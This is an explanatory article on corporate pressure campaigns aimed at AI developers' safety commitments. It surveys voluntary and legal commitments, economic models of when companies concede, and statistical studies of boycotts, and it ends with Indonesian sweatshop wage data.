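# Corporate pressure campaigns and AI developers' safety commitments

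## What corporate pressure campaigns are and what AI developers have promised

A corporate pressure campaign is an organised effort to make a named company change a practice by threatening it with harm or offering it a reward. The harm may be to the company's reputation, sales, legal position, or ability to hire staff and raise money. Labour groups ran such campaigns against clothing brands over sweatshops in the 1990s, and animal-welfare groups later ran them against food companies over caged hens. Advocacy groups now use them to press AI developers to adopt safety policies and keep the ones they already have. Scholars classify these campaigns as private politics, which means trying to change companies' conduct directly instead of through legislation or regulators.

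### The parts of a campaign

A campaign's target is the company it names. The demand is the specific change the campaigners want, and the company can end the campaign by agreeing to it and carrying it out. The threat is the harm the campaigners will do to the company while it refuses. The reward is what the company gets for agreeing, often little more than public praise and an end to the campaign. Follow-through means checking afterwards what the company has done, publicising failures and, if necessary, restarting the campaign.

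In a corporate pressure campaign over eggs, for example, an animal-welfare group might ask a restaurant chain to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a set year. If the chain declines, the group publishes footage from a supplier's sheds, pickets restaurants and files a shareholder resolution. It tells the chain that it will stop, and put out a friendly press release, once the chain announces a date. After the chain does so, the group asks every year what share of the chain's eggs is cage-free, and it names the chains that don't answer. The group targets the chain, which keeps no hens itself, because diners know its name but not the farm's. McDonald's made a promise of this kind in September 2015, when it gave its roughly 16,000 restaurants in the United States and Canada ten years to switch to cage-free eggs.

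A concession is a target's agreement to all or part of a demand, whether or not the target follows through. A commitment, called a pledge in the food industry, is a company's public promise about its future conduct. The compliance gap is the difference between what the company promised and what it did.

A pressure campaign targets a company directly, while lobbying targets legislators or regulators. Lobbying changes what the company does only if the state forces it to change. A march against AI in general may shift opinion, but no single company can end it by agreeing to something. Private advice is addressed to a particular company and often makes a precise request, but the company loses nothing by ignoring it. One organisation may do all of these in the same month, and many campaigns open with a polite private letter, which becomes part of the campaign once the company stands to lose something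 by refusing.

Demands also differ in how easily outsiders can check them and how much they constrain the company. An outsider can check whether a company has met a verifiable demand, such as publishing a report by a set date. A substantive constraint limits what a company may build or release, for example by requiring it to withhold a model that fails a test. Some demands are both, but those that are easy to check often constrain companies the least.

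### What AI developers have promised

Campaigners against an AI developer can usually quote a promise the company has already made, and the two sides then argue over whether it commits the company to anything. Most of these promises come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, but some signatories make chips, phones or business software instead.

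| Date | Commitment | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to July 2024 | White House voluntary commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI (July 2023); Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI (September 2023); Apple (July 2024) |
| From September 2023 | Safety frameworks | Each developer writes its own |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu AI; later 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia |
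| 29 September 2026 | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX) |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia; Sakana AI on one of two official lists |
| 4 December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Contributors from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI; accounts differ on whether the companies signed |

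In the White House commitments, the companies promised the Biden administration that they would test models before release, partly with outside experts, and share information about risks with governments and each other. They would protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and invite outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-made audio and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, research harms to society, and work on problems such as disease and climate change. For the first seven signatories, the promises covered only models more powerful than those then on the market. Almost none of the promises included a date or a number. When Apple joined the first 15 companies, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) described the commitments as "cornerstones of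 responsible AI innovation".

A safety framework is a developer's published policy naming dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each would trigger. The developer sets a threshold for each capability and tests its models against it during development. If a model reaches the threshold, certain safeguards must be in place before work continues. These are usually barriers that stop users from getting dangerous help from the model and security that stops thieves from copying it. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer holds back the release or, under stricter frameworks, the training.

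As of 2025, one rule in Anthropic's framework was that if a model could significantly help a person with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the company would deploy it only with stronger filters against misuse and tighter protection of its weights. Anthropic chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests, reads the results and can rewrite the policy. It published the first such framework in September 2023, and competitors followed. This spread of a commitment from one company to its competitors is called a cascade.

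**The Seoul commitments.** At a summit that South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks of this kind by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would define the threshold at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and explain how it would stay below it. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. Anyone can check whether a company published its framework on time. The promise not to develop or deploy is a real constraint, but each company decides where to set the threshold.

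**The Joint Commitment.** President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed this accord after a meeting at the White House. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* sets out its four layers:

1. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (how far they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to keep models from breaking into computer systems.
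2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes what does not.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives the reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". No one announced any means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised them before.

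The accord became easier to check on 3 December, when officials and the six companies agreed on dates, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies promised less firmly that they "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. None of the reported deadlines covers what the auditor may examine or whether the public will see its findings.

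Of the six companies in the Joint Commitment, only Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the Paris Call, a declaration that President Macron's government put forward in November. Developers who signed it commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. Their most concrete commitment is to build mechanisms that can shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The wording on outside testing is looser. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a company can argue that its present arrangements are enough. On internal governance, they "recognize the importance" of continuous risk management and of reporting lines that protect their own researchers. The declaration sets no deadlines. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French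 AI safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth.

It is hard to say who signed what, because published copies of the same declaration differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, and says the statement remains open to new endorsements. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments and nine companies, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom added and the Japanese developer Sakana AI missing. The Dutch copy and the host's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian copy does not.

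**The Dumfries House Principles.** King Charles III brought AI executives together at a Scottish country house in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British body that hosts policy discussions, then worked out ten principles with them in confidential talks. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) reproduces the headings, which include "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design". Some of the detail under the headings is more specific, such as the provision that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the gravest decisions about health, justice, education or security.

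It is doubtful that any company promised this. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* follows the BBC in calling the companies signatories. The organiser's announcement, Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), mentions people from those companies only as contributors to the text, and quotes an OpenAI executive who welcomes it. A campaigner can still compare a company's conduct with the principles, but the company can easily reply that it never promised to follow them.

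### Promises that have become legal duties

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and those with yearly revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. They must also issue a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The act protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

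Each developer still writes its own framework, sets the thresholds in it, and can loosen it as long as it does so publicly. But a large developer that ignores its framework now breaks the law, whereas in 2024 it would have broken only a promise. California does not require developers to hire an outside auditor, so that part of the Joint Commitment remains voluntary there.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows much the same model and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish and follow a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

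The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is binding law. It requires companies that offer the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and secure the models. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one accepted way to meet those duties. A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework, sends regulators a risk report on each such model before putting it on the market, and in many cases brings in independent evaluators. Signing is optional, but a company that declines, as Meta did, must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

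### Promise, compliance and cause

The evidence on pressure campaigns bears on three questions that are easily confused. The first is whether the company promised anything. This can be hard to tell even from the full text, as the Dumfries House Principles show, and a press release that announces a "commitment" may contain only verbs like "recognize" and "aim".

Another is whether the company complied. Watchdog groups work mostly on this. They are outside organisations that track companies' conduct against their promises and publicise what they find. A company can break a promise, or do what campaigners want without having promised to.

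It is also hard to tell whether a campaign caused a company to make a promise or to keep it. McDonald's announced its switch to cage-free eggs about a month before it began serving breakfast all day in the United States, so it had commercial reasons to think about eggs as well as pressure from activists. The Joint Commitment followed a run of hacking incidents involving AI models and developers' own calls to slow down, as Duball describes. A large developer that publishes a safety framework in California today may be responding to a campaign, but it would have had to publish one anyway.

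## Economic models of when a company gives in

To judge whether a campaign caused a concession, one has to know what the company would have done without it. Economic models of campaigns also compare two outcomes, what a company loses by giving in and what it loses by refusing. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2007) treats a campaign as a single take-it-or-leave-it offer from one activist group to one company.

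### The offer

The model reduces the company's conduct to a number, x. A higher x is closer to what the activist wants, such as a larger share of cage-free eggs or stricter testing of AI models before release. The company starts at x_0. The activist demands that it move to x_D, promises a reward worth r if it does, and threatens harm worth h if it doesn't. The company's profit at conduct x is π(x), which falls as x rises. It concedes if

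π(x_D) + r ≥ π(x_0) − h

The left side is what the company has after conceding, and the right side is what it has after refusing. The company gives in when the profit it would sacrifice by conceding is no larger than the reward and the harm combined.

Not every company calculates this way. With probability p the target is responsive and follows the rule above. Otherwise it is recalcitrant and refuses whatever the offer. The activist knows p but can't tell which kind of company it faces. If it values conduct x at v(x), pays c(r) to deliver the reward and pays g(h) to inflict the harm, it can expect

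p[v(x_D) − c(r)] + (1 − p)[v(x_0) − g(h)]

The activist pays for the reward only if the company concedes and for the harm only if it refuses. The activist runs the campaign if its expected payoff, after subtracting this spending, is at least v(x_0), its payoff from doing nothing.

### Solving for the best campaign

Baron and Diermeier work through a simple case in which the activist values conduct x at γx and the company's profit is a constant minus ηx. Giving a reward r costs the activist αr² and inflicting a harm h costs it βh², so each additional unit of either costs more than the last.

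| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| γ (gamma) | How much the activist values one unit of improvement |
| η (eta) | Profit the company loses per unit of improvement, or the marginal cost of conceding |
| α (alpha) | How expensive rewards are for the activist |
| β (beta) | How expensive harm is for the activist |

The activist has no reason to apply more pressure than the demand requires, so it applies just enough to make the company willing to concede, which means η(x_D − x_0) = r + h. One more unit of reward or harm therefore lets the activist ask for 1/η more improvement, which is worth γ/η to the activist.

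An extra unit of reward brings that benefit with probability p and costs 2αr with the same probability. The two p's cancel, and the best reward is

r = γ / (2αη)

An extra unit of harm also brings γ/η with probability p, but it costs 2βh with probability 1 − p, when the company refuses. The best harm is therefore

h = pγ / [2(1 − p)βη]

Adding the two and dividing by η gives the improvement the activist should demand:

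x_D − x_0 = (γ / 2η²) × [1/α + p / ((1 − p)β)]

The table below applies these formulas with α = β = 1 and γ = 2.

| Cost of conceding (η) | Chance the target is responsive (p) | Reward | Harm | Improvement demanded | Activist's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

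Raising η from 1 to 4 cuts the improvement demanded from 2 to 0.125, a sixteenth as much. Each unit of pressure produces a quarter as much improvement, so the activist also applies only a quarter as much pressure.

The expected gain shrinks by the same factor. It never reaches zero, because very small rewards and threats cost almost nothing in this version of the model. Real groups also have to pay for research, staff and lawyers before they can threaten anyone. If those fixed costs came to 0.1, the campaign with η = 1 would still be worth running, but the one with η = 4 would not. A demand that an AI developer withhold a finished model would probably have a much higher η than a demand that it publish a report, though how high depends on the AI industry and can't be derived from the algebra.

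### Why campaigns threaten more than they reward

The ratio of the best reward to the best harm is (1 − p)β / (pα). If rewards and harms are equally costly, the activist offers as much as it threatens at p = 0.5, and threatens four times as much as it offers at p = 0.8. The activist has to carry out a threat only if the company refuses, but has to deliver a promised reward if the company gives in. Threats therefore have a low expected cost when the company will probably give in.

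Activists also tend to choose companies with a high p, so actual campaigns are more hostile than campaigns against randomly chosen companies would be. Another drawback of rewards is that they make the targeted business more profitable and may attract investment, whereas harm discourages it. For example, if a group paid egg producers to improve their sheds, the number of sheds might increase.

Adding rewards to harm still lets an activist demand more. With η = 1 and p = 0.5, an activist using only harm or only rewards would demand an improvement of 1, while one using both can demand 2. Baron and Diermeier also expect campaigns to become more ambitious and more negative if the internet makes harm easier to inflict (a lower β).

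### Choosing a target, and looking tough

In the table, the activist's expected gain is sixteen times as large when p is 0.8 as when it is 0.2. All else being equal, an activist should choose the company most likely to give in. It should also prefer an issue with strong public support and a company that would find it expensive to fight.

This gives companies a reason to look stubborn. Suppose half of all companies are hard, with a 0.2 chance of conceding, and half are soft, with a 0.8 chance. Every hard company declares that it will never negotiate, and half of the soft ones bluff by saying the same. An activist who hears the declaration should infer a two-thirds chance that the company is hard and a 0.4 chance that it will concede. The best threat against such a company is about 0.67, compared with 4 against a company that has shown itself to be soft.

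A company can also fight a campaign once it has begun, for instance by disputing the activist's claims in public. In Baron and Diermeier's model, the activist's chance of winning is θh / (θh + f), where θ is public support for the campaign and f is how hard the company fights. If θ, h and f all equal 1, the activist wins half the time, and doubling public support raises that to two-thirds. The company fights if the activist is free to raise its demand after a victory. If the activist can commit to not raising it, a responsive company concedes at once and only a recalcitrant one fights.

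Two other models complicate the advice to pick the softest target. *Radical activism and self-regulation* (2023) considers activists who use non-violent civil disobedience to make firms meet high environmental standards. Their best plan is to disrupt the least vulnerable, most polluting firms and promise to leave the others alone in exchange for concessions. The activist negotiates with the whole group, and the softer firms yield without a campaign. Baron (2016), in *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism*, notes that some companies are too costly to target or have little to fear from a campaign. Activists responded by targeting those companies' suppliers or distributors.

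### Why companies don't move first

Everyone would often be better off if the company improved before the activist launched a campaign. In the first row of the table, a responsive company that faces the campaign spends 2 on the improvement and receives a reward of 1, for a net loss of 1. The activist expects to gain 1. Since the activist values each unit of improvement at 2, a voluntary improvement of 0.5 would leave it as well off as the campaign would, and would cost the company only 0.5. With p = 0.5, a bargain like this exists if β is at most three times α.

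But once the company has improved by 0.5, the activist can treat the new level as the starting point and launch its campaign anyway. In this version of the model, the activist's best demand is the same size wherever the company starts, so it asks for 2 more. The company loses 1.5 in total, whereas it would have lost only 1 by waiting. A company that foresees this won't improve early. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one side makes an investment it can't easily take back and the other then bargains as if the investment had never been made.

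One solution is for the activist to become known for leaving companies alone after they improve. A company has less reason to concede if it expects another demand straight away, so a group that plans to run many campaigns has an incentive to build that reputation. The same reasoning applies to delivering promised rewards and carrying out threats.

Threats are harder to make credible. In the last row of the table, the activist threatens harm of 4 because it expects to have to inflict it only one time in five. If the company refuses, inflicting the harm costs the activist 16, against an expected gain of 4 from the whole campaign, so the activist will be tempted to let the matter drop. Baron and Diermeier find that, however patient the activist is, it will do so if p is above some level. An activist facing a very responsive company therefore has to settle for a smaller threat.

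### Several possible targets

The hold-up problem eases when an activist has several companies to choose from but can't campaign against all of them. A company then only needs to make a competitor the more attractive target, and it doesn't have to trust the activist's word.

Baron and Diermeier compare the result to a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Companies bid with voluntary improvements, and the prize is to escape the campaign. In the first row of the table, where being targeted costs a company 1, it would improve by as much as 1 to escape, which is twice the 0.5 that would satisfy the activist if there were only one company. By threatening one campaign, the activist may therefore get more change across the industry than it could get from a single company. This race to the top is one way a cascade could start.

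Cooperative groups can benefit from the same threat. Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, model two companies and two activist groups. One group endorses a company that improves, and the other attacks whichever company is not endorsed. The more harm the confrontational group can do, the more the companies offer the cooperative group for its endorsement. Donors may therefore do best by moving money from the cooperative group to the confrontational one.

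The three researchers also had people play these roles in an online experiment about internet privacy. Offers rose with the threatened harm, as in the model. A company that already had a basic privacy policy offered less than its rival, but the cooperative group was still more likely to choose that company. The researchers designed the experiment to measure tendencies such as favouritism and say it does not test the theory. The players also were not executives with real sales to lose.

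Competition of this kind is expensive for companies, so they have an incentive to act together. Baron, Neale and Rao give several examples. The Rainforest Action Network, an environmental group, targeted Citigroup over projects that threatened ecosystems and indigenous peoples. Citigroup then joined three other banks to set up the Equator Principles, which are standards for the projects that banks finance. A decade later, 80 banks in 34 countries had adopted them. American timber companies responded to pressure from supporters of the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood, by creating their own sustainability standard. A joint standard may commit a whole industry to something that no company would do alone. It may also let companies agree on modest commitments and stop outbidding each other. The theory doesn't determine which will happen.

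### When a regulator may step in

Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* adds a government regulator and models how events unfold over time. The firm can choose at any moment to regulate itself permanently. The activist can start or end a boycott, which is costly to keep up. The regulator can impose a rule.

Egorov and Harstad (2018) explain in *Boycotts are more likely to be effective in industries which are highly competitive* that whether a company gives in depends largely on how competitive its industry is. Where many companies sell nearly the same thing, customers can join a boycott without giving up much. The company has thin margins and may never win them back, so it tends to give in quickly, or to act before a boycott starts. A boycott is hard to organise and easy to endure where there are few substitutes, so activists seldom try, and any settlement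 is likely to come from the regulator.

Egorov and Harstad illustrate this with two well-known boycotts. In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage tank, in the Atlantic, and governments supported the plan. Greenpeace organised a boycott, sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by 40 percent at one point, and Shell dropped the plan. Various groups boycotted Nestlé for more than a decade over its marketing of infant formula and achieved little until regulators stepped in. In Egorov and Harstad's account, drivers could easily buy petrol elsewhere, while Nestlé dominated its markets. But Shell also had to abandon only one disposal plan, whereas Nestlé would have had to change how it sold a product in many countries. In Baron and Diermeier's terms, Nestlé may simply have had the higher cost of conceding.

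Private politics may also make up for weak regulation. *The Rise of NGO Activism* (Daubanes and Rochet, 2019) models a regulator that may approve a harmful industrial project under the industry's influence. An activist group may then oppose the project, and under some conditions this makes society better off.

Companies can use small concessions to avoid government regulation. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek strict rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. An activist who wins an industry-wide voluntary standard may therefore prevent a law that would have required more.

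### Promises the models assume companies keep

All these results rest on strong simplifications. In Baron and Diermeier's basic model, the activist knows exactly how much profit each improvement would cost the company, which outsiders rarely know. The company's profit depends only on its own conduct, so the model leaves out competitors who take its customers while it holds back. Statistical studies can test how often real companies behave as the models predict.

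For safety commitments, the most important simplification in these models is that they treat conceding and complying as the same act. The company moves to x_D and receives its reward. Baron and Diermeier examine at length whether the activist will keep its word, but the company in their model cannot break its own. Egorov and Harstad also rule out backsliding by making self-regulation permanent. Real companies usually announce a change in advance, often by years, and are praised when they announce it.

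In the first row of the table, the company concedes because the reward of 1 and avoiding the harm of 1 together cover its cost of 2. If the company gets the reward for the announcement alone, it already has the reward when the time comes to comply. Keeping the promise then costs 2, while breaking it costs at most 1, and only if the activist notices and inflicts the harm it first threatened, so the company breaks the promise. If the activist has only a 50 percent chance of noticing, the company will carry out an improvement of no more than 0.5, a quarter of what it agreed to.

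The activist can improve its chances by withholding the reward until the company complies, asking for steps it can check along the way, or making a broken promise more damaging than a refusal. Without such measures, a company that would lose a great deal by conceding does better to promise whatever the activist asks and then not do it, whereas in the original model it would refuse.

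## Statistical studies of boycotts, protests and company concessions

In the models, the outcome depends on the harm, the reward and the cost of conceding, which outsiders can seldom observe. Researchers therefore rely on the company's share price, newspaper reports about the campaign, and the company's own announcements.

### Share prices

An event study estimates how a company's shares would have performed without the campaign and compares that with how they did perform. The researcher works out how the shares usually move with the market and then calculates

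abnormal return = R − (α + βR_m)

where R is the return on the shares that day, R_m is the return on the whole market, and α and β come from earlier months of trading. If α is zero, β is 1.2 and the market gains 0.5 percent, the shares should gain 0.6 percent. If they gain only 0.1 percent, the abnormal return is −0.5 percent.

*Social Movements as Extra-institutional Entrepreneurs* (King and Soule, 2007) examined 342 protests covered by The New York Times. On average, the protests lowered share prices by 0.4 to 1.0 percent, mostly on the day of the protest and the day after, according to Brigham Young University's *BYU study*. Each paragraph of newspaper coverage was associated with a 0.1 percent fall in share price. Neither the number of protesters nor a call for a boycott made a difference. King inferred that investors were reacting more to new information about the company than to any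 immediate loss of sales.

The main weakness is that editors probably print more paragraphs about protests that do more damage. In the university's own example, from April 2006, a group of Mohawks blocked freight trains in Ontario, the newspaper ran 13 paragraphs, and the railway's shares ended up 5.8 percent below their expected return. At a tenth of a percent per paragraph, the fall should have been 1.3 percent, but stopping trains costs a railway money even without news coverage. The protests in the sample are also old. CJR's *To the Ramparts!* (2007) dates the coverage to between 1962 and 1990.

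For *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, King (2011) had research assistants search five national newspapers for boycotts of publicly traded companies in the United States between 1990 and 2005. They found 133 boycotts aimed at 189 targets, and King could analyse 177 of those targets. He estimated each company's normal stock returns from 239 days of trading before the boycott, then added up the abnormal returns for the day of the announcement and the day after. He excluded cases where the company had other important news, such as an earnings report.

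The average fall was 0.46 percent, or $46 million for a company worth $10 billion, and was barely statistically significant. The standard deviation was about 3.6 percentage points, nearly eight times the average fall. If the returns followed a bell curve, around 45 percent of the targets did better than expected when a boycott was announced.

King then looked for what made the fall larger. Demonstrations, celebrity supporters and the size of the sponsoring group made no detectable difference, but the choice of target did. Large companies lost more, companies with plenty of spare cash lost less, and companies ranked high on Fortune magazine's list of most admired firms lost less than unranked ones.

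Press coverage followed a different pattern. Boycotts of companies in the top tier of the Fortune list drew 4.4 times as much coverage after the first reports as boycotts of unranked companies, and celebrity support multiplied this coverage by about 3.9. Boycotts by large organisations received over ten times as much as those by informal groups. These ratios are based on small counts, since no boycott in the study had more than six follow-up articles.

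Coverage seemed to hurt companies as it accumulated. When a newspaper reported on a boycott again, each earlier article was associated with an additional fall of 0.63 percent. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) simplifies this to an average fall of 0.7 percent for every day of national coverage. But in King's own estimates, with other factors at their averages, another day of reporting was associated with a rise of 0.37 percent, and falls appeared only as earlier articles accumulated.

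The fall in the share price reflects investors' guesses about how the whole dispute will end, so it isn't necessarily a measure of the harm, h, in Baron and Diermeier's model. The price falls by the damage investors expect from the campaign if they think the company will refuse, and by the cost of conceding if they think it will concede. A campaign with an expensive demand could therefore depress the shares even if the activists had little power to hurt the company in any other way.

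Some of the harm boycotts do to companies may not show up in two days of stock trading. Corporations and Health's *Blacklisted Businesses* reports that politicians returned a larger share of companies' campaign contributions after boycotts.

### How often companies concede

King estimates that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some sort of concession. Some of the demands behind this figure cost the target very little. Withdrawing one advertisement counts as a win, as does a much larger concession such as rebuilding a supply chain. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that showed a Black man with a gold Toyota logo set into his tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and said it would increase its spending with minority businesses by 35 percent.

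*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) examines which companies concede to boycotts, using boycotts reported in national newspapers. King argued that activists' success depends on the target's circumstances as well as their own strength, so a company that has recently lost sales or reputation should be more likely to concede. Companies conceded more often when a boycott received a lot of coverage, and coverage had a stronger effect on companies whose reputation had already declined.

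This is useful for choosing a target, but it doesn't prove that publicity causes concessions. Reporters may write more about boycotts that already look likely to succeed. A company in trouble may also have been planning to change anyway and used the boycott as an occasion to do it.

In 2011, King told well-regarded companies that they were better off conceding early, before the coverage overwhelmed them. He later suggested, in an article from Northwestern University, that targets might do better to "wait it out", because campaigns have multiplied and the public can't pay attention to so many at once. He gave no data on whether the newer boycotts succeed less often.

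### Which campaigns the studies leave out

A success rate of one in four is puzzling if activists choose the companies most likely to give in, as they should according to the models. One explanation is that companies willing to concede do so after a private letter or a threat, so nobody announces a boycott. Samples drawn from newspaper reports would then contain mostly companies that had already refused once, and would understate what campaigns achieve.

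Other kinds of selection bias make campaigns look more effective than they are. Selection bias arises when the cases a researcher observes differ systematically from the cases the conclusion is meant to cover. Suppose that ten companies in an industry of 100 each have an 80 percent chance of conceding to a campaign, while the other 90 each have a 10 percent chance. Activists who can identify those ten and target only them will win 80 percent of the time. A campaign against a company picked at random would win 17 percent of the time. The 80 percent figure would badly mislead a group that had to target one particular company, for instance because it trained the most capable AI models.

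King found that companies were more likely to face a boycott if they ranked high on the Fortune list, had been boycotted before, or belonged to an industry that activists often boycott. Lenox and Eesley (2009), in *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets*, used a simple model of an activist campaign to predict which firms activists would target and how those firms would respond, then tested the predictions on environmental campaigns from 1988 to 2003. Studying targeting and response together matters because a trait that attracts activists, such as a famous brand, may also make a company more or less willing to concede.

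Newspapers then report only some of these campaigns, favouring large organisations and famous targets. A small group's boycott of a little-known supplier usually goes unnoticed. King's sample therefore omits boycotts that received no coverage, which he argues makes his estimates of what attracts coverage too low, if anything. His argument doesn't apply to the success rate. If unreported boycotts mostly fail, as seems likely, less than a quarter of all announced boycotts succeed.

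Statistical corrections help with part of this. In *Keeping up Appearances*, a later study of how companies respond, McDonnell and King (2013) first estimated each company's chance of facing a boycott, partly from how often activists had boycotted the company and its industry in the previous five years. They then included a term derived from that estimate when they analysed the response, and their conclusions barely changed. But such a correction depends on good data about why activists chose a company, and activists often know things that no database records, such as that a senior executive privately agrees with them.

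### Good publicity as a substitute for conceding

A company can try to repair its reputation without doing what activists want. In 1990 Christian Leadership for Responsible Television boycotted Burger King for sponsoring programmes the group considered immoral. After two months Burger King paid for newspaper advertisements declaring its support for traditional American values on television.

McDonnell and King measured how common this is by counting "prosocial claims", press releases in which companies publicised good works such as charitable gifts, disaster relief and environmental programmes. They compared 221 boycotted companies with 221 others that were similar in size, reputation and record of such claims.

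The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group exposed to an event with the change over the same period in a similar group that was not. Anything that affected both groups equally cancels out, and researchers attribute the remaining difference to the event, assuming the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

The boycotted companies issued an average of 2.4 such press releases in the six months before the boycott and 3.4 in the six months after it. The average for the comparison companies fell from 2.6 to about 2.4. Relative to the comparison companies, the boycott was associated with a little over one extra press release per company. Each additional newspaper article about the boycott raised the rate of prosocial claims by about 12 percent.

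None of the releases issued after a boycott mentioned the boycott. They were no more likely than earlier releases to announce a donation, and the donations they announced were no larger. So the companies talked more about their good works, but there is little sign that they became more generous.

The figures don't show whether companies issued these releases instead of conceding or in addition to it. The comparison group is also imperfect, because the researchers could match companies only on what they could measure, and activists may have chosen their targets for other reasons. Still, the result suggests that activists shouldn't take a burst of good publicity as a sign that the company is about to concede.

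### Effects on companies that no one targeted

Studies of named targets miss any company that changes because it fears being targeted next. Research on environmental campaigns indicates that many firms start to regulate themselves before anyone targets them, which would fit the models in which companies compete to avoid being chosen. If a campaign also leads the target's competitors to improve, a researcher who uses those competitors as the comparison group will underestimate the campaign's effect.

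McDonnell and King worried that a boycott might also threaten the target's competitors, which is one reason they didn't match companies by industry in their main analysis. As a check, they matched 50 of the boycotted firms with competitors in the same industry. The competitors' prosocial claims fell slightly, from an average of 2.10 to 1.86, so there was no sign that they had felt threatened too. But the check covered only claims in press releases, so it would have missed a competitor that quietly changed its suppliers.

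### The sweatshop campaigns in Indonesia

The most detailed evidence that a campaign changed what companies did, as well as what they announced, comes from Indonesian factories in the 1990s. In response to a US threat to withdraw trade privileges over labour rights, Indonesia's government roughly doubled the real minimum wage. At about the same time, activists publicised conditions at factories supplying Nike, Reebok and Adidas. The minimum wage applied to all manufacturers, but the activists concentrated on textiles, footwear and clothing, so Harrison and Scorse (2004), in *Moving Up or Moving Out?*, could separate the two effects.

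The study used a compulsory government survey that covered nearly every manufacturer with more than 20 employees, about 13,000 in 1990. It compared 1990 with 1996, the year before the 1997 currency crisis. A later version, Harrison and Scorse (2005), *Improving the Conditions of Workers?*, reports average yearly pay for production workers in 1996 dollars.

| Plants | 1990 | 1996 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
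| Exporters in targeted industries | $623 | $886 | +$263 |
| Exporters in other industries | $824 | $905 | +$81 |
| Foreign-owned, targeted industries | $756 | $967 | +$211 |
| Foreign-owned, other industries | $1,517 | $1,618 | +$101 |
| Domestic, targeted industries | $459 | $613 | +$154 |
| Domestic, other industries | $483 | $661 | +$178 |

Pay at exporters in the targeted industries rose by $182 more than at other exporters. The corresponding gap for foreign-owned plants was $110, which could have arisen by chance. Plants in the targeted industries that had no foreign owner and sold only within Indonesia saw no extra rise in pay, so the benefit doesn't seem to have spread to them.

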